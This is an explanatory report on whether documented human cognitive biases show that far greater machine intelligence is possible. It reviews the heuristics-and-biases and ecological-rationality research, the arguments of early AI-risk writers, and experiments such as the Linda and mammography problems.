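# Human cognitive biases as evidence that far greater intelligence is possible

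## Biases, heuristics and what room above human intelligence would mean

Psychologists have documented many errors that people make, repeatedly and in the same direction, when they estimate probabilities, predict outcomes or choose between options. Between about 2002 and 2014, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argued that these errors show human thinking falls well short of correct reasoning, so a machine could in principle think much better than any person. Whether this argument holds depends largely on how good human mental shortcuts already are, given the brains people have and the surroundings in which they use them.

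### Biases, heuristics and norms

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of correct reasoning. The word "systematic" separates a bias from bad luck. Bensinger, in *Biases*, an introduction to a collection of essays by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains the difference with an urn that holds seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone draws ten balls and scales up the result to guess how many of the hundred are red. The guess will usually miss, since a draw of ten contains exactly three red balls only about 28 percent of the time. But the misses fall on both sides of the truth, and bigger draws shrink them. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, the guesses err in one direction, and drawing more balls from the top may not help. A cognitive bias resembles the second case, except that the fault lies in the person and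 not in the sample. (Statisticians also use "bias" for one component of a model's prediction error, which is a separate matter.)

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which made the term familiar, begins with an example from eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks. This rule has some validity, because in any one scene distant objects look more blurred than near ones. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days. The same rule therefore produces both good and bad judgments, and a person who dropped it without a better rule to replace it would lose the good ones too.

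To call any of this an error, a researcher needs a norm, a standard for judging what is right or wrong. For judgments of probability, the usual norm is Bayes' rule, a theorem that says the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to belong to an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Any one sketch provides equally strong evidence in both conditions, so only the starting odds should make the answers differ. The odds of "engineer" should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high in the first condition. Participants gave practically the same answers in both. With no sketch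 at all, they used the proportions correctly, answering 0.7 and 0.3. But when a sketch was written to contain no relevant information (a married man of 30, able, motivated and well liked), they answered 0.5 whichever pool it came from.

The norm in that experiment is hard to dispute because the experimenters stated the proportions. In other experiments, psychologists disagree about which norm applies, and this divides the field into two traditions.

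### Two traditions and their common ancestor

Both traditions descend from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, the idea that people choose with limited information and computing power and that a theory of rational choice should account for those limits. Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed taking account of the simplifications a chooser may make to bring a problem within "the range of its computing capacity". He treated these limits much like an animal's top running speed, which helps determine what options it has. Such a chooser tends to "satisfice", taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon later contrasted this kind of theory with what he called substantive rationality, under which the right behaviour depends only on the situation and the person's goals. By that older standard,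 a chess player who cannot calculate every line to the end of the game falls short of rationality at almost every move.

Tversky and Kahneman founded the heuristics-and-biases programme, which infers mental shortcuts from systematic errors. Its researchers set problems that logic or probability theory can answer, look for answers that are wrong in a consistent direction, and ask what rule would produce those errors. The 1974 article names three rules. People judge whether something belongs to a category by how much it resembles the typical member (representativeness). They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and they estimate a number by starting from one already at hand and adjusting it, usually too little (anchoring). The engineers and lawyers problem is a case of representativeness, because a sketch resembles the stereotype of an engineer equally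 well however many engineers are in the pool.

The other tradition, led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, studies ecological rationality. It judges a heuristic by how often it succeeds in a particular environment. In *Environments That Make Us Smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer follow Simon in comparing mind and world to the two blades of a pair of scissors, because nobody can explain how scissors cut by looking at one blade. One of their examples is the recognition heuristic, which a person uses when they have heard of only one of two tennis players and predict that this player will win. Novices followed the rule in about 90 percent of their predictions for Wimbledon. A forecast based on their pooled recognition was right in 72 percent of the men's matches of 2003, compared with 69 percent for the ratings of the tournament's experts. The rule works where people talk most about whatever is biggest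 or most successful, and fails elsewhere. People seem to notice when it will fail. Few rely on name recognition to judge the size of Chernobyl, because they know they heard of it for another reason.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their reputations suggest. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes the heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective", and Todd and Gigerenzer accept that experimenters can lead people to use a heuristic in the wrong environment and make mistakes. They disagree about how to score performance, since researchers in the first tradition check answers against a theorem, while those in the second count successes in a particular setting. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, go further and claim that a biased mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased mind that processes everything.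 If they are right about the situations people mostly face, a list of biases is a poor guide to how much better anyone could do.

### What the AI risk writers meant by intelligence

The claim that machines could far surpass people in intelligence needs a definition of intelligence that applies to both. Most writers on AI risk took theirs from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), in which two computer scientists surveyed psychologists' definitions and identified what they had in common. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an external environment. Many refer to some kind of success, which implies a goal, and many stress learning, which implies situations nobody could fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences,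 Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) adopted it as a fair summary of most other definitions.

Legg and Hutter also gave the sentence a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes, an idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. No physical computer could run AIXI in full, so neither people nor machines can reach the top of this scale.

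The formula does not count the resources an agent uses, so an agent that reaches its goals by enormous calculation scores as well as one that reaches them with little. Some AI risk writers therefore used a variant that divides success by the resources used, which makes intelligence a kind of efficiency. For example, if a machine scored 80 on a test using 100 units of computation and a person scored 70 using 20, the machine would be more intelligent by the first definition. The person would be more intelligent by the second, with 3.5 points per unit against the machine's 0.8. The choice of definition matters a great deal for the argument from bias, because an error caused by a shortage of computing power counts against human intelligence under the first definition but may not under the second. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts that the researcher Pei Wang made such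 a shortage part of his definition of intelligence, which is the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

### Why headroom needs a task and a measure

Headroom is the distance between human performance and the best possible performance on a stated task, by a stated measure. Unless both are stated, we can't say how far "far above human intelligence" is. In noughts and crosses, a careful adult never loses, and no machine can do better than that, so the headroom is zero. There is enormous headroom in the same game if the measure is moves per second.

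IQ cannot measure a machine many orders of magnitude more intelligent than any person. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ score gives a person's standing relative to a group of other people, with the average set at 100, which is why they wanted an absolute scale. As a half-joking example of a badly chosen scale, they mention that if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

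Even with an absolute scale, we still have to decide how to combine different tasks. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, and they choose to favour simple environments, which others reject. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on prediction and treatment choice with missing data, supports testing decisions across many environments but finds no good reason to favour simple ones. The weighting affects the size of the gap as well as the ranking. Machines passed people long ago, and by a huge factor, if most of the weight goes to long multiplication, but nothing will ever pass people if it goes to games like noughts and crosses. It is safer to state headroom for each task and to be wary of any single total.

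### Three parts of the distance from perfection

Even on a single task, the gap between a person's score and a perfect score combines different kinds of shortfall. This report separates them to sort the evidence, though neither research tradition divides them in this way. In the invented example below, a person answers 100 yes/no questions about uncertain events, and the scores are long-run averages.

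| Who answers | Correct answers | Loss against the row above | Name of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with perfect foresight | 100 | | |
| The best reasoner with the available information | 80 | 20 | Information limit |
| The best method a human brain could run | 75 | 5 | Resource shortfall |
| The person | 70 | 5 | Design shortfall |

No reasoning can remove the information limit, because the available information does not settle the answer. Suppose that on every question the evidence makes one answer 80 percent likely. Always picking that answer is correct 80 percent of the time on average, and no other way of using the same evidence does better. The resource shortfall comes from the brain's limited speed, memory and computation, while the design shortfall comes from using worse methods than the same brain could run.

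In this example the person gets 30 questions wrong, but the best reasoner would get only 10 more right, so counting all 30 errors as headroom would overstate it threefold. That difference can still be worth a lot on another measure. If each question were a one-dollar bet at even odds, the person would finish 40 dollars ahead and the best reasoner 60, or 50% more.

Missing information limits performance far more on some real tasks than on others, and on some it is no limit at all. Tversky and Kahneman asked students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, records more days on which over 60 percent of the babies are boys. If boys and girls are equally likely, probability theory implies about 55 such days a year at the small hospital and about 25 at the large one, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. Of the 95 students, 21 chose the small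 hospital and 53 answered that the two would be about the same. The students had all the information they needed, so their errors were entirely errors of reasoning. In tennis, the forecast that got 72 percent of Wimbledon matches right got 28 percent wrong, and nobody knows how many of those any forecaster could have predicted. Some matches are decided by events such as an injury in the third set, which a forecaster may have no way to foresee.

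Better evidence can raise the information limit. In the invented example, a new instrument might increase the reliability of the evidence from 80 to 90 percent, and the best reasoner's score would then rise to 90. So the headroom depends on whether the task is to answer from the existing evidence or by any available means, including new experiments. Legg and Hutter's definition supports the wider reading, since their agents act on the world as well as observe it, and a mind that chose its experiments better would gain more than the 10 points in the example. But people can use a new instrument too, and greater intelligence wouldn't shorten the wait for some evidence, such as five-year survival rates in a trial.

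The other two parts are harder to tell apart. A researcher can count the person's score and, where the probabilities are known, calculate the best reasoner's, but the score of 75 is hard to establish because nobody has a list of all the methods a brain could run. The difference still matters in practice. A machine with no more computing power than a brain could close the design shortfall, and so might the person, with the right training. Closing the resource shortfall takes more computing power, which a person can sometimes get by using pencil and paper.

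A cognitive bias may come from a design flaw or from a shortage of resources. Sotala allows for both when he describes some biases as assumptions that fail in a modern environment and others as the best a mind can do with human computing resources. He gives the example of someone who, asked how much a company will have grown in five years, answers with how fast it has grown so far. Slower, explicit thought would bring up reasons why the growth might stop, so the same brain can evidently do better, and the error looks like a design flaw. But slow thought uses time and attention that the person may need for something else. The quick answer could therefore be the best one available to a brain with so little of either, in which case the error comes from a shortage of resources, and the wrong forecast alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

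## What early AI risk authors inferred from human biases

Most of the writers who cited human error as evidence that superhuman machines are possible worked for, or published with, the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They mainly asked what would happen once a machine could redesign itself. Biases were one of several reasons they gave for expecting such a machine to overtake people, so the argument usually takes up a paragraph or a page in a work on another topic.

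### How the argument developed

In the earliest of these texts, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky already concluded that far greater intelligence is possible, but he hardly used human biases as evidence. He proposed a theory of the parts that a general intelligence needs, and near the end he listed ten advantages that other kinds of mind might have over human ones. None of the ten concerns mistakes in judging probabilities or weighing evidence. The closest is freedom from "evolutionary misoptimizations", meaning traits that helped our ancestors reproduce and now work against what we want. His examples are about motivation. People who could edit their own minds, he wrote, would crave lettuce, enjoy the treadmill and turn down their boredom at tax time. He knew the research on judgment, since his bibliography includes Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article and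 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's 1996 paper, "Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?"

In 2002 Yudkowsky argued mainly from evolution that far greater intelligence is possible. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and modern humans were the first to cross the threshold for rapid cultural growth, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit on all possible minds lay exactly at their level. He also warned programmers to be careful about removing features of the mind that look pointless, because in disputes over whether a trait has a function, those who think it does "usually win". He expected the mind to contain a huge number of small, effective optimisations, and any faults to be concentrated in its higher organisation, since deliberate thought evolved last. If he was right, errors in deliberate reasoning come from the part of the mind most likely to have faults, and the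 rest may work much better.

By 2010 biases had become a separate argument that far greater intelligence is possible. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, borrowed a list of their harms from the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Biases lead people to make bad investments, fall for manipulation, send innocent people to prison, and join financial scams big enough to crash a national economy. Sotala wrote that a mind without these biases would reason more reliably and might exploit ours. His 2012 survey added biases with a social origin. People may have evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, such as confidence in their own success, whether or not the beliefs are true. If this tendency is strong enough, he argued, a mind without it could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories.

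Luke Muehlhauser's short popular essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) lists five ways machines could surpass people: faster signals, longer chains of sequential steps, more hardware, greater rationality, and the ability to inspect and edit their own workings. Muehlhauser wrote that human brains "do nothing like optimal belief formation or goal achievement", whereas machines could run computable approximations of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. He called this design a leading paradigm, though the most capable systems since then have been trained neural networks. His survey with Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), contrasts *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, with Homer Simpson.

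Yudkowsky (2013) made the strongest version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on whether a machine that improves its own thinking would get large or small returns. He wrote that part of his confidence in large returns came from cognitive science, including research on heuristics and biases, which suggested to him that humans are "very far short of optimal design". He thought it fair to fault the human mind because most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He concluded that there is "great visible headroom" above human intelligence.

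In a footnote to the same report, Yudkowsky admits that no single study shows this. He describes the conclusion as an impression that people get from long acquaintance with the field. His one example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. People, whose minds have about 10^14 processing elements, usually fail it at the first attempt. He adds that the example has little force for anyone who doesn't know how many similar results there are. An overall impression of a literature can be good evidence, but this literature consists largely of problems that researchers chose because people's mental shortcuts fail on them. Someone who read it for years would come away thinking that people reason badly, whether or not they usually do.

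The argument seems to have been used only briefly. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, also lists ten advantages of digital minds, including faster components, larger storage, easy copying and editable software, but it does not list freedom from bias.

### The steps of the inference

None of these writers set the argument out in full. To get from experiments on human judgment to the possibility of better minds, it needs at least five premises:

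1. On many problems, people depart from the norm in a consistent direction.
2. The norm is the right standard for those problems, so people who depart from it achieve less of what they want.
3. People already had the information that a better answer requires, so the fault lies in their reasoning.
4. There is a better method, and a physical machine could run it at an acceptable cost in time and computation.
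5. The problems are typical enough of what intelligence is for that doing better on them means being more intelligent in general.

Experiments directly support the premise about consistent departures. The other premises need separate support, and how much they have depends on the example. In the engineers and lawyers problem, neither the norm nor the information available to participants is in doubt. The better method also took little effort, since with an uninformative sketch it meant repeating a number participants had been given. Multiplying three-digit numbers is an even clearer example, because the answer is beyond dispute and a pocket calculator can find it.

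But people rarely need to multiply in their heads or sort strangers into engineers and lawyers, so these examples give little support to the premise that the problems are typical. Sotala's example of guessing how much a company will grow is much closer to the problems that intelligence has to deal with, but nobody knows how good a forecast the available information would allow, or how much work it would take to produce. This difficulty applies to the inference in general, because experimenters get a clear norm and complete information by simplifying the problem, which makes it less like the ones people usually face.

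A defender could reply that people use the same reasoning habits for every problem, so a fault that appears in a simple problem will also appear in a complicated one. That may be true of neglecting base rates, the starting proportions that participants ignored when they read the sketches. But showing this would require evidence from complicated problems, because a habit that reduces accuracy in a laboratory may save time or prevent some other mistake elsewhere.

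### Four conclusions of different strength

The premises can support at least four conclusions, ranging from modest to dramatic, and the writers did not always say which they meant.

| Conclusion | What it claims | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Some improvement is possible | A mind could reason better than people do on some problems | All of them |
| The improvement is large | The gap is wide across many kinds of thinking | Yudkowsky in 2013; *Plenty of Room Above Us* |
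| Humans are near the bottom | Most of the possible range lies above people | *Plenty of Room Above Us*, on the range that physics allows |
| Machines can get there | People, or machines that people build, can construct the better minds | Yudkowsky in 2013; *Plenty of Room Above Us*; Sotala leaves the extent open |

A single well-established bias that is easy to correct shows that some improvement is possible. People differ in how prone they are to biases, so some brains evidently avoid at least some of them already. To show that a large improvement is possible, a writer would also need to know how much harm the errors do and how many of them better reasoning would prevent. A long list of biases doesn't establish either. A hundred biases that each reduce accuracy by a tenth of a percent, on problems that seldom arise, would matter less than a single one that ruins most long-term plans. Sotala's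 list of scams and wrongful convictions does address harm, but a scam also needs a swindler and a wrongful conviction may rest on false testimony, so better reasoning by the victim or the jury would prevent only some of them.

Biases reveal very little about whether humans are near the bottom of the range of possible intelligence. They show how people depart from a norm on particular problems, but the highest possible general intelligence is unknown. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser supports the claim that humans are near the bottom by pointing out that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between the village idiot and a mouse. This is a reason not to treat human differences as the full scale, but the comparison covers only the range below people and doesn't show how far the range extends above them. His reasons for calling the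 human level "a minor pit stop" are mostly about hardware, such as the size of the skull and the slow firing of neurons.

In their 2012 survey, Muehlhauser and Salamon are more cautious, claiming only that humans are unlikely to be near the ceiling of intelligence. That could be true even if humans were halfway up the range. Bostrom inferred from evolution that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. This places humans near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, which could be at any distance from the maximum possible.

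Even if far better minds are possible, people may not be able to build them. Sotala thought this depended heavily on whether digital minds are easy to understand and modify. The core of intelligence might be a compact theory, like relativity, or a collection of separate tricks, in which case progress could be difficult and slow. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle," in which each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power than the last, so a self-improving machine soon stops making progress. He rejects this position mainly because the fossil record shows no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each improvement in the brains of human ancestors. This reasoning does not use biases, which show where human thinking falls short but not how hard it would be to build something better.

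Yudkowsky also said that his case would hold without the psychological evidence. He argued that there is no known reason why building minds should suddenly get much harder just above the human level. So rejecting the argument from bias doesn't refute his view of machine intelligence, and his confidence in that view is a poor guide to how much the biases prove.

### Biases compared with speed, memory and copying

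The lists of machine advantages include both better reasoning and better equipment. To separate the two, we can imagine a machine with the same speed, memory and size as a human brain, and with no copies of itself. If it still outperformed people, it would have to be using better reasoning methods. Biases are direct evidence only for this kind of advantage.

Speed alone doesn't correct a bias. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 percent faster than its rivals would gain more than a month of thinking time each year. But a fast mind that ignored base rates in a quick judgment would make the same mistake slightly sooner, unless it used the extra time to check its answer. Copying has a similar limit. On assumptions he considered fairly conservative, Sotala estimated that one digital mind could put 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers. If all 12,000 had the same bias, averaging their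 answers would not remove the error.

The bias argument mattered more to Yudkowsky than its length suggests, because he expected better algorithms to contribute more than speed and did not think sped-up humans would be superintelligences. He therefore needed evidence that the brain's methods, and not only its components, could be improved, and biases seemed to provide it.

Yudkowsky's example of multiplication is hard to classify. People fail at it largely because they can't hold all the intermediate results in their heads, and pencil and paper solve the problem. That looks like a shortage of memory, which would make it a resource shortfall. Yudkowsky could answer that the brain as a whole has plenty of resources. His 2002 paper gives the brain 10^14 synapses, and neurons that fire up to 200 times a second, so it could pass at most about 2 × 10^16 signals a second. Multiplying two three-digit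 numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications and some additions. The shortage exists only because deliberate thought cannot draw on the rest of the brain, and Yudkowsky had complained in 2002 that the brain is very poor at moving processing power from one subsystem to another.

This answer is fair for multiplication, but it doesn't show that the brain is badly designed overall. The tissue that cannot multiply does other work, such as seeing and controlling movement, and Sotala emphasises that specialised systems are much more effective than general-purpose ones. A brain that could use its visual system for arithmetic might see less well. To show that the whole brain is badly designed, someone would have to describe an arrangement of the same tissue that does better across all the tasks that matter, and none of these writers does so.

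Sotala cites some evidence from software that methods can improve enormously while the hardware stays the same. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. If the brain's methods are as far from the best as the planning software of 1988 was, they could improve a great deal without new hardware. This example shows that improvements of this size occur in software, but the brain's methods may have much less room to improve, because natural selection has been shaping nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, while programmers had been working on such software for only a few decades.

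### Sotala's reply to the defenders of heuristics

Both of Sotala's papers cite a work from the rival tradition, Gigerenzer and Brighton's 2009 article in defence of heuristics, and answer it the same way. Sotala argued that, whether biases are outdated rules or the best use of a small brain, an AI could overcome most, if not all, of them by rewriting its algorithms to suit the environment or use its growing resources.

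Self-editing should work well against biases that come from outdated rules. If a habit suited life on the savanna but fails in a stock market, a mind that can edit itself only has to notice the failure and find a better rule. Noticing may take time if the rule seldom fails, because there will be little evidence of the problem. Still, people replace some of their habits through training, and a mind with direct access to its own workings should find this easier.

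When a habit already makes the best use of a small brain, how far a more powerful machine could improve on it depends on how much accuracy rises with computing power. Suppose accuracy on some task rises by one percentage point each time computing power increases tenfold. A machine with 10,000 times the brain's power would then gain four points. That would be a real advantage, perhaps a decisive one in a competitive market, but few people would call it a different order of intelligence. If each tenfold increase added ten points, the same machine would gain forty. We cannot tell from the list of human biases which case is closer to the truth, because the list records the errors but not how much computing power it would take to remove them.

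Sotala also argued that a lack of computing power causes some of the errors. He cited a finding by Stanovich and Richard West that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to several biases, including overconfidence and hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable all along. The correlation fits his explanation, but it also fits others. People who do well on intelligence tests have usually had more schooling, and may have learned the rules that the experimenters were testing. Even if Sotala's explanation is right, the finding covers only differences among humans, so it doesn't show what a thousand times more computing power would do.

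His two categories leave out the possibility that a shortcut makes up for a lack of data. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information can improve predictions no matter how much computing power is available, because a complicated method can fit chance features of a small sample as if they were a real pattern. If they are right, a machine with the same data and unlimited computing power would do best to use the shortcut too, and on that task it would have no advantage over a person who already used it.

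A machine could still test a simple rule and a complicated one on past cases and keep whichever predicted better, so it need not do worse than a person. It might also collect far more data than anyone could read, and then the complicated rule might predict better. But that advantage would come from access to information, and a person with the same data and a computer could share it.

Sotala's reply therefore refutes the idea that good human heuristics would make superior machines impossible, since a heuristic that is best for a brain need not be best for a data centre. But the reply also weakens the argument it defends. If most biases result from the brain's small size, they are a side effect of the hardware gap, which Sotala and Muehlhauser had already counted separately as an advantage, and so they add no separate evidence that human thinking has room for improvement. Sotala comes close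 to saying this in 2012, when he lists overcoming biases among the advantages that better hardware makes "greatly stronger".

### The LessWrong discussion

Some of the same people had discussed the rival view on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, before either of Sotala's papers appeared. A post there, *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, presents the case for human heuristics to readers used to hearing the case against them. Sotala almost certainly wrote it, since the site's index of his posts includes it, and it appeared by 23 December 2009, when another post linked to it. The post contrasts the site's usual view, that the mind is a "dirty, jury-rigged hack", with the possibility that the mind makes nearly the best use of its computing power. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would need more computation than any brain could supply.

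Most of the post summarises a 1996 article by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, who simulated people guessing which of two German cities is larger. A rule that used only the single best clue available was right 65.8 percent of the time on average, matching the most accurate of the more elaborate methods. One commenter objected that the contest could have been rigged, and another that for any rule, somebody can find a problem on which it excels. Both worries are reasonable for a single simulation. Someone replied that later research had tested the rule on other problems.

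The author did not accept the view he was presenting. In a comment that appears to be his, he wrote that human algorithms are nowhere near optimal, but that the other side deserved more attention than the site had given it. The discussion then turned to AI. If human heuristics are near-optimal, that could be evidence against the claim that machines will surpass people at about the time computers match the brain's processing speed. A system that reasons by clean principles might need ten times the brain's computing power or more to cope with the real world. The first AIs might therefore have to rely on shortcuts, which would give them their own biases. Sotala similarly conceded in 2010 that the first AIs might start with even more severe limitations than people have.

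This is an argument for a delay, probably a short one. Yudkowsky assumed in 2002 that computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about five years. A factor of ten is also small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of how much computing power a human-level mind needs. Those in Sotala's survey range from 10^11 operations a second for a purpose-built AI to 10^25 for a detailed simulation of a brain.

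More fundamentally, near-optimal heuristics would undermine the risk writers' assumption that a machine with no more computing power than a brain could surpass people by running better software. That assumption depends on human software being poor. If human software is nearly as good as a brain can run, the machine could match people but would then need more hardware, data or time to surpass them. Superhuman machines would still be possible, but human errors would be no reason to expect them as soon as hardware matched the brain.

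Other commenters on *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* doubted that the brain's methods were anywhere near optimal, even for a brain. One listed reasons from an article by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom: our environment has changed, evolution optimized for a different goal from ours, and natural selection cannot reach some designs. Another asked how much the environment had really changed. A third thought that people should not be compared with perfect Bayesian reasoning, because the best method for a mind with unlimited resources is unlikely to be the best for a mind with few. He or she proposed comparing both with "algorithm X", the best way to make decisions with the resources and options that people actually have. Nobody in the discussion could say what algorithm X was, or how far people fall short of it.

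## Laboratory experiments: what a reasoning error measures

Psychologists measure the share of people who give the wrong answer to a set problem. This is easier than measuring how far people fall short of "algorithm X", the best that a brain could manage, which nobody has done. To infer a shortfall in intelligence from the share of wrong answers, we have to assume that the experimenters' answer is correct, that participants understood the question as the experimenters meant it, and that the mistake would put people at a disadvantage outside the laboratory. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for at least one famous experiment.

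### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students chose which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first.

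They broke the rule that P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). The rule holds for any probabilities, so the experimenters could score the answers without knowing anything about Linda. They called the mistake the conjunction fallacy and explained it by representativeness. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people judged resemblance when asked about probability.

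Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the rule harder to miss. They changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which statement they would rather bet ten dollars on, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. Training helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent made the mistake.

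Practising physicians made the same error about medicine when the same researchers asked them to rank, by likelihood, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, and partial paralysis is very unusual. The physicians ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than partial paralysis, and an average of 91 percent broke the rule over five problems of this kind. Of the 62 who answered a question about how they had read "paralysis", 60 said that they had allowed for other symptoms, so a misreading of the word does not explain the result.

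A small change in the wording of another problem eliminated most of the errors. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. For 65 percent of the students, the second estimate was higher than the first. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25 percent, and to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. These were all untrained students at one university, so the 65 percent error rate applies to such students answering one version of the question and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of human reasoning.

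### The dispute over what "probable" means

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events. On their view, the theory assigns no probability to whether one particular woman, Linda, works in a bank, so an answer about her cannot violate it.

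Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, also objected that "probable" in ordinary speech can also mean plausible, credible or well supported by the evidence. Listeners generally assume that a speaker gives them details for a reason, but anyone who applies the conjunction rule can ignore the description of Linda. Participants may therefore conclude that the experimenter wants to know which statement fits the description better, and "feminist bank teller" is a sensible answer to that question.

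To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule, and then asked them all to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant whose German was too weak to understand it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. In a second study, some students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description before they reached the question about probability. This reduced violations from 88 to 59 percent, and from 82 to 27 percent among students thinking aloud. In a third study, 20 students estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, and none of them broke the rule.

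These samples are small, and the Munich students explained the word after answering the problem, so they may have been describing how they reached their answers. Misunderstanding the word also can't explain the result of an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman left it out. They described 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up in consecutive rolls. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence has a more typical share of green, but it can't appear without the shorter one appearing inside it. About 65 percent of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence.

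The two sides ran experiments together, reported in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked separate groups of participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or were both bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, and expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the conjunction effect. The three experiments gave mixed results.

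Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. On average, those asked about bank tellers estimated 9.9 in 100, and those asked about bank tellers and feminists estimated 18.8. The average was 19.6 with the clearer phrase, so an ambiguous "and" was not the cause. But the effect did not appear for a second character, James, the rebellious son of bohemian artists. The average estimate for "Republicans and artists" was 15.2, slightly below the 18.4 for Republicans alone.

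Frequencies eliminated the error for Hertwig and Gigerenzer's 20 students but not for Chandrashekar and colleagues' participants, probably because the studies were designed differently. The 20 students each estimated all the groups, so they could see that one group contained another. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked each person about only one group, so participants had nothing to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought the second design was closer to everyday life, where a doctor or an analyst concentrates on a single event and nobody points out the larger class it belongs to.

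Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 percent to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47 percent to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. Adding a plausible cause made the break seem more than three times as likely. This finding supports the AI risk writers better than the original Linda result does, because governments and companies plan around scenarios of this kind.

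### The mammography problem

In 1982 the physician David Eddy published a problem about breast cancer screening that became a standard test of how people use base rates. In the usual version, 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer. The screening detects 80 percent of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of the women without cancer. People have to estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

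Bayes' rule gives the answer. The chance that a woman has cancer and tests positive is 0.01 × 0.80, or 0.008. The chance that she does not have cancer and still tests positive is 0.99 × 0.096, or about 0.095. Positive results of both kinds therefore make up about 0.103 of the total, and the share that come from women with cancer is

0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percent.

Most of the doctors Eddy asked informally put the chance of cancer given a positive test at about 75 percent, nearly ten times too high. They seem to have confused it with the chance of a positive test given cancer.

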